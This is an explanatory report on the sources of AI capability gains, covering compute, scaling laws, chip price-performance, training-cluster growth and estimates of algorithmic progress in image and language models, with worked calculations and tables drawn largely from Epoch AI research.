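# What drives gains in AI capability: compute, better chips, training data and algorithms, and whether synthetic data can replace human data

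## How compute, data and methods combine to make a model more capable

The capability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system depends on how much computation its developers use to train it, what data it learns from, and how good their methods are. In large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, all three have improved together. A developer with more chips usually also gathers more text, cleans it more carefully and adopts the latest training methods, so a new model outperforms an old one for several reasons.

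Researchers disagree about how much of the gain in AI capability comes from compute and how much from better methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that compute and algorithmic innovations rise so closely together that it is hard to attribute gains to either. The answer matters for forecasts, because progress should slow when spending on chips slows if compute drives most of the gains, while a laboratory with few chips might keep up if methods do.

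### Training and its cost

A language model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It processes text as tokens, which are on average a little shorter than a word. In pre-training, the first and usually longest stage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each point in a passage. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens.

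The loss measures how well a model predicts tokens. It is the average, over many tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, so a lower loss is better. A loss of 1.97 means that the model is typically about as uncertain as someone guessing the roll of a seven-sided die.

Developers then begin post-training, in which they train the model using example answers, human ratings or reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and a reward signal strengthens the behavior that worked. Post-training turns a text predictor into an assistant or an agent.

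Developers count compute in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on numbers. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave a simple way to estimate it. For every token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations to make its prediction. Working backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter costs about twice as much again, 4N. That makes 6N per token, and for D tokens

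C ≈ 6ND

For example, Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took about 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²) = 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The rule leaves out some smaller costs, but they change the total only slightly. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022), which introduced Chinchilla, counted the operations in full for six models and got totals between 0.99 and 1.10 times the simple estimate.

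### The scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from model size, data and compute. To find one, researchers train many fairly small models on different amounts of text and look for a curve that passes close to all the results. The best-known form comes from Hoffmann and colleagues:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will write next. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. These two terms shrink as N and D grow, at rates set by the exponents α and β. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

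Suppose a developer has 100 times the compute used to train Chinchilla. Putting numbers into the formula shows why increasing only one input can reduce the model's loss only so far.

| Training run | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 100× compute, all on size | 7 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 0.016 | 0.075 | 1.909 |
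| 100× compute, all on data | 70 billion | 140 trillion | 0.082 | 0.014 | 1.913 |
| 100× compute, split evenly | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |
| Unlimited size, same data | no limit | 1.4 trillion | 0 | 0.075 | 1.892 |
| Unlimited data, same size | 70 billion | no limit | 0.082 | 0 | 1.899 |

The even split reaches a lower loss than either an infinitely large model trained on Chinchilla's text or a model of Chinchilla's size trained on infinite text would reach. The largest models used to fit the law had about 16 billion parameters, so these figures are extrapolated far beyond the measurements and only illustrate the law's shape.

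Researchers took some years to arrive at the even split. Kaplan and colleagues had already found that returns diminish when either N or D stays fixed, but they concluded that most of any new compute should go into model size. With ten times the budget, they recommended training a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers largely followed this approach. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and each was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and was trained on even fewer tokens.

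Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. They attributed much of their disagreement with Kaplan's team to the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters and which developers lower during a run. Kaplan's team had used the same learning-rate schedule for every run, regardless of length. Losses measured partway through such a schedule are too high, which distorted the estimate of how much data a model needs. Kaplan's models were also much smaller, many with under 100 million parameters.

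Chinchilla was trained to test whether a smaller model with more data could outperform a larger one, Gopher, on the same compute budget. It had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and was trained on more than four times as many tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% and Gopher scored 60.0%. Its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the rule of thumb for compute-optimal training, which divides a fixed compute budget between model size and data to get the lowest loss.

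Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split in three ways in that paper, but one estimate was wrong. Fitting the formula above implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the other two methods gave about 20. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of dots in a published chart, fitted the formula again and got about 20. The original team had averaged the errors instead of summing them, which made the fitting program stop too early, and had then rounded the constants in print. The early stop also produced implausibly narrow error margins, which would have required more than 600,000 training runs, when the team probably had fewer than 500.

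The correction also roughly halves the estimate of Chinchilla's loss due to limited data, from 0.142 to 0.075. The old and corrected constants therefore give very different estimates of how much more text would help, even though they come from nearly the same set of experiments.

This kind of fragility is common. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that choices about the formula, training setup and curve-fitting can lead to significantly different conclusions, and that many papers omit details needed to check their results. Researchers also haven't settled on a formula. *Skaling* (2026) combines Chinchilla's exponents with the way Kaplan's equation ties size and data together, and it extrapolates more accurately than the Chinchilla form in most of its tests. The broad lesson that size and data have to grow together does not depend on any one set of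 constants.

The 20-to-1 ratio minimises loss for a given training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), many developers train smaller models on far more text than the ratio would give, because small models are cheaper to run.

### Why compute and data are not separate causes

Since C ≈ 6ND, compute already includes the number of training tokens, D. A developer who follows the compute-optimal recipe with 100 times more compute will train a model about 10 times larger on about 10 times more text. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a compute-optimal model with a trillion parameters would need about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and 21 trillion tokens. Attributing the improvement from such scaling to compute, and then a further share to more data, would count the same tokens twice.

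The formula leaves out the quality of the text. D is the number of tokens, so a page of careful explanation counts the same as a page of spam. Better text changes the constants instead. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by Bi and colleagues (2024) in which the best ratio of tokens to parameters was lower for higher-quality data. The formula also assumes fresh text, since Hoffmann's experimental runs each used less than one full pass through their data. So the useful question about data is whether better text, or the supply of new text, has an effect beyond the number of tokens, which compute already includes.

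### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

Researchers compare a better method with more compute by estimating how much compute would produce the same improvement. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) defines the compute-equivalent gain as C′/C, where C is the compute used to train a model, with or without the improvement, and C′ is the estimated compute the unimproved model would need to match the improved model's performance.

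Suppose a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP scores 60% on some test. The developer then filters the training text more carefully and trains a new model with the same amount of compute, which scores 70%. If reaching 70% with the old text would have taken 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the better filtering has a compute-equivalent gain of 5. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by this gain, so the new model's effective compute is 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

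If the developer also uses four times as many chips for the next model, physical compute rises to 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and effective compute to 2 × 10²⁵, 20 times the starting point. Because the factors multiply, it is natural to split the credit by logarithms, which gives 54% to the filtering and 46% to the chips. Many of the percentages in this debate come from calculations like this one.

The sum assumes that a gain of 5 at one scale remains a gain of 5 at a larger one, which is disputed. It also doesn't separate the effect of a better algorithm from that of better text, since either could have produced the same 5. According to a post in Epoch AI's newsletter, what researchers usually call "algorithmic progress" may consist largely of improvements in data. "Software progress" is a safer name for the two together.

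The gain also depends heavily on the test. OpenAI's 2022 model InstructGPT was a version of GPT-3 post-trained to follow instructions, using about 0.3% of the original training compute. Davidson and colleagues estimated that this gave a gain of a factor of more than 3,900 on following instructions, more than 130 on some other language tests, and no gain on many others. They worked from published results and ran no experiments, so most of their figures are rough lower bounds. Even so, the gains vary so much between tests that it makes little sense to give a single figure for a method.

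### Loss, benchmarks and a combined index

Loss is a useful measure because it falls smoothly and predictably as compute grows. But it depends on the text and on how the developer splits that text into tokens, so the losses of two companies' models are often not comparable. Loss can also make progress look small. In the table above, 100 times more compute lowers total loss by only 4% but removes more than half of the loss that training could remove. Loss on ordinary text is also a poor measure of the gains from post-training, which aims to make models do tasks well.

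Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks, come closer than loss to measuring what users care about, but a model with lower loss does not always score higher on them. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of a large test collection, yet did worse on four of the 57 MMLU subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. Benchmarks also have a limited range. Weak models all score near the bottom and strong ones near the top, so a large improvement at either end barely changes the score, while the same improvement in the middle raises it sharply.

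The Epoch Capabilities Index is meant to get around this by combining many benchmarks into one scale. Ho and colleagues set out the method in the *Rosetta Stone* paper. They give each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and assume that a model's score depends on the gap between the two along an S-shaped curve. The score is 50% when the two are equal and flattens out towards 0% and 100% as the gap widens. They then compute the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores, which in the paper were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test can be compared through other models that share tests with both. The current index draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. Its units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of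 174, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*.

A single capability score is useful because models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. The median rank correlation across the benchmarks Epoch AI compared was 0.73, although comparing models from very different years raises the correlation. A single score still hides differences between models. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall, by 166 to 164, but behind it on software, by 164 to 167. Developers can also tune their models to well-known benchmarks, and any resulting inflation carries over to the index.

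The choice of unit affects whether progress seems steady or explosive. Frontier scores on Epoch AI's index have risen roughly in a straight line for long stretches. The evaluator METR instead measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete at a given success rate. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to about a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, a straight-line rise on the index corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon.

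Estimates of software progress vary in the same way. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, compared the loss of models from 2012 to 2023 on standard texts. They found that the compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months, a gain of a little under threefold a year. The *Rosetta Stone* paper used the index and more recent models, and found a gain of about sixfold a year. The two papers cover different periods as well as using different measures, so the choice of measure alone does not explain the gap.

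The figure of 6 is also much less certain than it looks. To convert index points into compute, Ho and colleagues had to estimate how many points extra compute adds when the training recipe stays the same. They had enough data to do this for only three model families, all from Meta's LLaMA series. Using the rate from LLaMA 2, they get software progress of a factor of 4 a year. Using the rate from LLaMA 3.1, where extra compute added fewer points, they get a factor of 20, because the method attributes to software any gain that compute does not explain.

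## How much of the growth in compute comes from better chips

A developer can get more compute by spending more on chips or by buying chips that do more work per dollar. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models, the largest of their day, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Price-performance, the computing speed that one dollar of chips buys, has grown 49% a year since 2023.

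These figures fit together, since 3.5 × 1.49 is 5.2. Logarithms again give a natural way to divide the credit:

ln 1.49 / (ln 3.5 + ln 1.49) = 0.40 / 1.65 = 0.24

By this calculation, better chips supply about a quarter of the growth in compute and higher spending supplies the rest.

The close fit is partly luck. The price-performance trend covers only the years since 2023, and the longer-run pace is slower. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI used a gain of 35% a year, which would lower the chips' share to 19%. The cost figure is also uncertain, because the dashboard gives no method for it and Epoch AI estimated elsewhere that spending on large training runs has risen only 2.4-fold a year. If compute grew 4.2-fold a year, as Epoch AI found for the period since 2018, that estimate would leave 39% of the growth to better chips and anything else that increases compute per dollar.

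Individual training runs give an answer between these extremes. Epoch AI's cost estimates include these three:

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost (2023 dollars) | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | $2 million | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $40 million | 5.3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | $500 million | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ |

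From GPT-3 to Grok 4, training compute grew about 1,600-fold, as cost grew 250-fold and compute per dollar grew 6.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, better chips therefore account for 25% of the growth in compute. The costs are rounded and cover only the part of the chips' working life that each run used up. They also exclude staff, who account for 29–49% of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, according to another Epoch AI estimate.

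### Faster chips, more chips and longer runs

Training compute equals the speed of each chip, times the number of chips, times the length of the run, adjusted for the time chips spend idle. Epoch AI measured how fast each of these grew, using 63 models released since 2018 that were among the ten largest of their time. Each year, speed per chip grew by a factor of 1.41, the number of chips by 1.69 and the length of runs by 1.53. On a logarithmic scale, faster chips account for about 27% of the growth, more chips for 40% and longer runs for 33%. Among the five largest models of each period, the share from more chips was higher, at 48%.

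The 27% is close to the earlier figure of a quarter, but speed per chip is different from speed per dollar because newer chips cost more. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* compares two flagship chips from Nvidia, the leading designer. The P100 cost $5,700 in 2016, and the H100 cost $34,000 in 2022. The H100 did 17 times as much computation per dollar, but each chip also cost six times as much, so a split by price would count some of its extra speed as spending.

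### Where the gains come from

Manufacturers have packed more transistors into each chip, and designers have used them better. Training a language model mostly involves multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices. Modern AI chips contain matrix units, circuits that multiply and add whole blocks of numbers at once, so they need fewer instructions for the same amount of arithmetic.

Chips have also become faster by using numbers with fewer bits. A 16-bit format can represent 65,536 values, an 8-bit format 256 and a 4-bit format 16. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less data movement, so halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed. They also introduce rounding errors, and developers had to learn where in a calculation these errors do little harm. The gain from lower precision therefore comes partly from better training methods, though it appears in the statistics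 as faster hardware.

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* estimates that over ten years, better hardware cut the power needed for a given amount of training compute 12-fold, and using lower-precision numbers cut it another 8-fold. On a log scale, lower precision accounts for 46% of the combined gain. Chips have already gone from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit and 4-bit ones, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go lower.

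A chip can also do arithmetic faster than its memory can supply the numbers. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* gives the example of a model with 1.6 trillion 8-bit parameters spread over 20 H100s. To produce one token, the chips need about 0.05 milliseconds for the arithmetic but 27 milliseconds to read all the parameters from memory, so they would use only about 0.2% of their arithmetic capacity. Processing many tokens together raises that share greatly, because the chips can then use each parameter many times each time they read it.

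Pre-training works this way, so slow memory limits it less than it limits reinforcement learning, where the model has to write out its attempts token by token. Newer chips have much faster memory. Nvidia's H100 reads 3.35 terabytes a second and its later B200 reads 8, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. Arithmetic speed alone is therefore an incomplete measure of hardware progress. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its 8-bit arithmetic speed grew only 2.6-fold.

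In a large training run, thousands of chips must also exchange results at every step, and a slow network leaves them idle. Nvidia now sells systems that connect 72 chips with very fast links, so they can share work almost as if they were one machine.

### Energy efficiency and actual speed

Energy efficiency is the amount of computation a chip does per unit of electricity. Epoch AI estimates that leading chips become about 40% more efficient each year, although its doubling time of 2.7 years implies 29%. Nvidia's B200, from 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as its A100, from 2020, an improvement of 32% a year. Efficiency has improved at about the same rate as price-performance, so a dollar of new chips draws about as much power as it used to. Electricity makes up only 2–6% of the cost of developing a frontier model, but a data center with a fixed power supply can add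 computing capacity only by installing more efficient chips.

These measures usually start from a chip's peak speed, which no training run sustains. Utilization is the share of peak speed that a run achieves. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can do 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so at full speed these chips would have done about 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations. The table above estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵, which implies a utilization of about a third. That estimate probably draws on the same leak, so this calculation is more an illustration of utilization than an independent measurement.

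Rising utilization would give developers more compute from the same chips. Epoch AI had estimates for only 22 models. It found that utilization rose about 1.1-fold a year, but the uncertainty interval includes no change. If the increase is real, it accounts for about 7% of the growth in compute.

### What a dollar has bought since 2023

The figure of 49% a year comes from an Epoch AI study of the prices and sales of 24 AI chips from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. For each quarter, Epoch AI divided the total computing performance of the chips sold by total inflation-adjusted spending on them, so a chip that accounted for half of the spending got half the weight. The averages below are derived from the study's published figures.

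| Quarter | Spending (2025 dollars) | Share spent on Nvidia's Blackwell chips | Average performance per dollar (H100 in 2025 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | $3.8 billion | 0% | 0.92 |
| Late 2023 | $15.5 billion | 0% | 0.89 |
| Spring 2024 | $26.9 billion | 0% | 0.98 |
| Late 2024 | $38.5 billion | 20% | 1.29 |
| Spring 2025 | $42.9 billion | 60% | 1.96 |
| Late 2025 | $60.1 billion | 79% | 2.32 |

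Price-performance barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips after the H100. A smooth trend fits this pattern poorly. Epoch AI's 90% interval for annual growth is 36% to 66%, and comparing just the first and last quarters gives 40%.

The average also depends on which companies' chips people bought. By the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e scored 5.88 on the same scale and Amazon's Trainium2 scored 4.38, far above any Nvidia chip. Part of this gap arises because Epoch AI used what Google and Amazon paid their manufacturing partners, but used market prices for Nvidia, which include a large profit margin. If Nvidia cut its margins, measured price-performance would rise even if its chips didn't improve.

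The study covers the purchase price of the chips but not of the servers around them, and it uses peak speeds from specification sheets. It treats the H200 as an H100, so it does not account for the H200's faster memory.

Epoch AI measured performance by multiplying each chip's peak speed by the number of bits in the number format it used. A chip that does 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second therefore gets the same score as one that does 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations. This stops manufacturers from raising their scores merely by switching to shorter numbers. But if a developer can train equally well with 8 bits, the second chip does twice as much useful work, and the score doesn't reflect that.

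The opposite error is also possible. Nvidia's GB300 scores higher than the slightly older GB200 mainly because it is faster at 4-bit arithmetic, which doesn't help a developer who trains with 8 or 16 bits. Counts of training compute treat every operation as one FLOP, regardless of how many bits it uses. The calculation at the start of this section therefore combines two different units, which is another reason not to read much into its neat result.

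Two datasets still support the rough estimate that better price-performance accounts for about a quarter of the growth in compute. In the chip-sales data, quarterly spending grew 16-fold between early 2023 and late 2025 while performance per dollar grew 2.5-fold, so better price-performance accounts for 25% of the growth in computing power sold. Human Progress describes a separate dataset of more than 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025. The performance of the leading machines grew 2.5-fold a year while their hardware cost doubled each year, so better price-performance accounts for 24% of the growth.

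### Whether spending could have done it alone

Better chips account for a quarter of the growth in compute, but without them today's models would have been far more expensive to train. At the price OpenAI paid for compute when it trained GPT-3, Grok 4's training run would have cost about $3.2 billion instead of $500 million. GPT-4's successors would also have needed enormous numbers of the older chips, and enough buildings and power to run them.

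Spending probably depends on the price-performance of chips. Companies pay for large training runs because they expect the models to be worth the money, and at six times the price xAI might well have trained a smaller model. Better chips would then have caused some of the growth in budgets, an effect that a split by logarithms cannot show.

Even so, budgets grew much faster than chips improved. At 2025 prices, a developer with GPT-3's $2 million budget could have bought about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than OpenAI used for GPT-3.5 in 2022. At 2020 prices, a developer with Grok 4's $500 million budget could have bought about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times what OpenAI used for GPT-4.

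Companies are still raising their budgets quickly. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year. These sums also pay for experiments and serving customers, so they are not the cost of training any one model.

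### The largest runs

In 2016, Google used 800 graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common kind of AI chip, for one of the largest training runs of its day. Meta used 16,384 H100 GPUs to train Llama 3.1 in 2024, according to Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said these were Blackwell chips and that there are plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online next, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026).

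OpenAI's Astra has the highest training compute estimate of any model, about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Our World in Data. OpenAI has not said how long the training run took. A B200 chip can do about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so 100,000 of them running at a third of their peak speed would need about ten weeks.

Astra's run used about 45 times as much compute as GPT-4's on roughly four times as many chips, so each chip did about 11 times as much work. Better chips supplied most of the increase by that measure, but only 26% to 34% when measured by performance per dollar. Blackwell chips cost much more than A100s, and in Epoch AI's price-performance study they do only 2.7 to 3.6 times as much work per dollar.

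The record for training compute has recently grown more slowly than fivefold a year. Astra used less than twice as much compute as Grok 4, which came out 14 months earlier. Between GPT-3 and Astra, growth averaged about 3.6-fold a year, though GPT-3 was unusually large for 2020, which lowers the average. Growth is uneven even within one company. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI. The recent trend is hard to establish because about half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database, including many of the newest leading models, have no compute estimate.

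Developers have far more chips than they use in a single training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had computing capacity equal to 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, 17 times its capacity two years earlier. About half of its compute that year went to serving users, and much of the rest to research. The largest known data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has the capacity of about 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028.

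### Power, memory and time

OpenAI's power capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, enough for about 1.5 million average American homes. New sites on this scale take about two years to build, and limited grid capacity can delay them further. Oracle's Larry Ellison said the site in Abilene, Texas, could grow to as many as 20 buildings, but The Information reported that the grid operator could supply only eight until new transmission lines were ready. Some companies build their own gas-fired power plants to avoid the wait.

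According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the main shortages in chip supply in 2025 were of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins memory and processor into one unit. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most high-bandwidth memory. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, argues from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit.

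Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in compute since 2018, but a run can become too long to be worthwhile. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a certain date. Starting earlier allows more computing time, but it commits the developer to older chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate r, a run of L years produces effective compute proportional to

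L × e^(−rL)

This is highest when L = 1/r. Epoch AI assumed that algorithms improve threefold a year and price-performance 1.35-fold, so r = ln(3 × 1.35) = 1.40. The best value of L is therefore 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's median estimate (90% interval: 6.1 to 14.2 months).

The best length for a training run depends heavily on how fast methods improve. If software improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the best length falls below six months. The argument also assumes that a developer cannot upgrade during a run, although Epoch AI thinks engineers can add new chips partway through.

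Training runs have grown about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. At that pace they would reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, developers could keep compute growing at the same rate only by adding chips faster, either in larger data centers or across several data centers linked for one run.

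## The case that more compute explains most of the gains

Many researchers think AI systems have improved mainly because training compute has grown. The best-known argument for this view is Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective".

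His explanation is that researchers plan as if the compute available to them were fixed. That makes building in what people know about the problem the obvious way to improve a program, and this usually helps at first. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and before long a simpler method that can use far more of it overtakes the specialized one.

In 1997, for example, a chess program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. About 20 years later, Go programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves beat top human players. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learn from data replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes.

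Sutton's essay is about which methods win in the long run, and it doesn't estimate how much of the improvement came from compute. Search and learning are themselves methods, and researchers had to find ways to make them work at scale. For chess, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) cites an analysis by Tom Adamczewski in which better hardware contributed about twice as much to the improvement as better software.

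Epoch AI makes a similar claim about today's systems, writing on its dashboard that "the story is dominated by scale" because training with more compute, power and data has consistently produced better models. Training compute for the five largest language models of their time has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. Methods also improved over those years, so this growth alone doesn't show how much of the progress came from compute.

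### Shapley decomposition

A Shapley decomposition is a way to divide a joint result among its causes. Suppose a developer replaces an old model with one that uses both more compute and a better method, and also tests each change on its own. The scores are:

| | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Old compute | 40% | 50% |
| New compute | 60% | 80% |

The score rises by 40 points, but each change's share of that gain depends on which comes first. If the developer increases compute first, compute adds 20 points (40 to 60) and the method adds 20 (60 to 80). If the developer introduces the method first, the method adds 10 points (40 to 50) and compute adds 30 (50 to 80). The Shapley decomposition averages the two orders, which gives compute 25 points (62.5% of the gain) and the method 15 (37.5%).

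The two changes add a total of only 30 points when tested separately. The other 10 appear only when the developer makes both changes, and the decomposition splits them evenly. An even split is a reasonable convention, but the scores don't prove it is right. With three causes, there are six possible orders to average.

In some fields, researchers can test both old and new programs on both old and new computers. Ho and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment on SAT solvers, programs that search for a way to make a logical formula true. The experimenters ran solvers from 2019 on computers from 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. The two pairings solved a similar number of problems, so software had improved about as much as hardware.

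Running the same experiment on language models would be expensive because it would require training old designs with today's compute. Researchers usually fit a formula to published results instead and use it to predict how the old designs would have scored. The accuracy of their percentages therefore depends on the accuracy of the formula.

### Image classification

Erdil and Besiroglu applied this method to about a hundred models that identify what a photograph shows. All of the models had taken the same test, ImageNet. The formula, leaving out random error, is

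accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. C rises with the logarithm of training compute, D rises with the logarithm of the number of training images, and both rise with the year of publication. The formula multiplies the two terms, so a shortage of either compute or data limits accuracy. The year is a proxy for better algorithms, so any steady improvement that compute and data do not explain counts as algorithmic progress.

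Epoch AI's summary of the study attributes roughly 45% of progress to compute, 45% to algorithms and 10% to data. These are rounded figures for results that vary a great deal between pairs of models:

| Earlier model | Later model | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% | none added |
| AlexNet | ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet50 | ViT-e | 34% | 41% | 25% |
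| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

In a simple average over all 11 pairs in the study, compute accounts for 43% of the gain, algorithms for 41% and data for 17%. Algorithms mattered most in the early years after AlexNet, the 2012 network that made deep learning popular. In the later pairs, compute and data together account for about two-thirds to three-quarters of the gain.

Erdil and Besiroglu also estimate that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given accuracy every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. OpenAI researchers had earlier found a halving every 16 months by measuring how much compute newer models needed to match AlexNet. Such estimates depend heavily on the target accuracy. In Erdil and Besiroglu's data, the halving time is 7.7 months for 60% accuracy and less than one month for 88%, because early models could hardly have reached 88% however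 much compute they used.

### Language models from 2012 to 2023

Compute and algorithms have contributed about equally to progress in image classification. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, found that compute contributed more than algorithms in language models. They collected results for more than 400 models and had enough information to use 231. Each model's loss was measured on one of three standard text datasets, two from Wikipedia and the third Penn Treebank.

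The fitted formula adapts the Chinchilla scaling law:

L = A/(N × e^(aY))^α + B/(D × e^(bY))^β

N and D are parameters and training tokens, as before, and Y is the number of years since a starting date. The formula treats a newer model as if it had more parameters and training tokens than it does, and the rates a and b set how fast this advantage grows. Ho's team usually left out E, the loss that no model can remove, because they could not estimate it precisely from their data.

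Training compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate a + b and doubles every ln 2/(a + b) years. The constants in the first version of the paper imply a = 0.06 and b = 0.90, which gives a doubling time of 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. The published median is close to that, at 8.4 months.

Nearly all of this gain comes from b, which measures how much a model learns from each token. But neither rate is statistically distinguishable from zero on its own. Raising one in the fit lowers the other, so only their sum is well determined. The formula also cannot be used to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better text.

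Ho's team published two versions of the paper with different error margins:

| Version | Formulas used | Median halving time | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Preferred formula | 8.4 months | 4.5 to 14.3 months (95%) |
| March 2024 | Ten best formulas, pooled | 7.8 months | 1.5 to 17.6 months (95%) |
| Later conference version | Preferred formula | 6.1 months | 3.3 to 11.3 months (90%) |
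| Later conference version | Wider set of formulas, pooled | 7.5 months | 1.7 to 22.5 months (90% or 95%) |

The abstract of the first version gave an interval of about 5 to 14 months, from the preferred formula alone. The abstract of the conference version gave about 2 to 22 months, from the pooled results. The interval widened mainly because it now included uncertainty about which formula is right. (The conference version calls it a 90% interval in the abstract and a 95% interval in the main text.)

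The wider interval probably reflects the uncertainty better. It runs from halving every 22 months, which means that methods improve about 1.5-fold a year, to halving every two months, which means 64-fold. Ho's team is skeptical of the fast end.

Epoch AI's summary attributes 60–95% of the gains to more compute and training data, and 5–40% to new algorithms. These ranges show how the best estimate varies between pairs of models, and the true uncertainty is larger. In the conference version, algorithms account for 44% of the gain between a 2012 model and a 2016 one, but 5% between a 2018 model and GPT-2, released in 2019.

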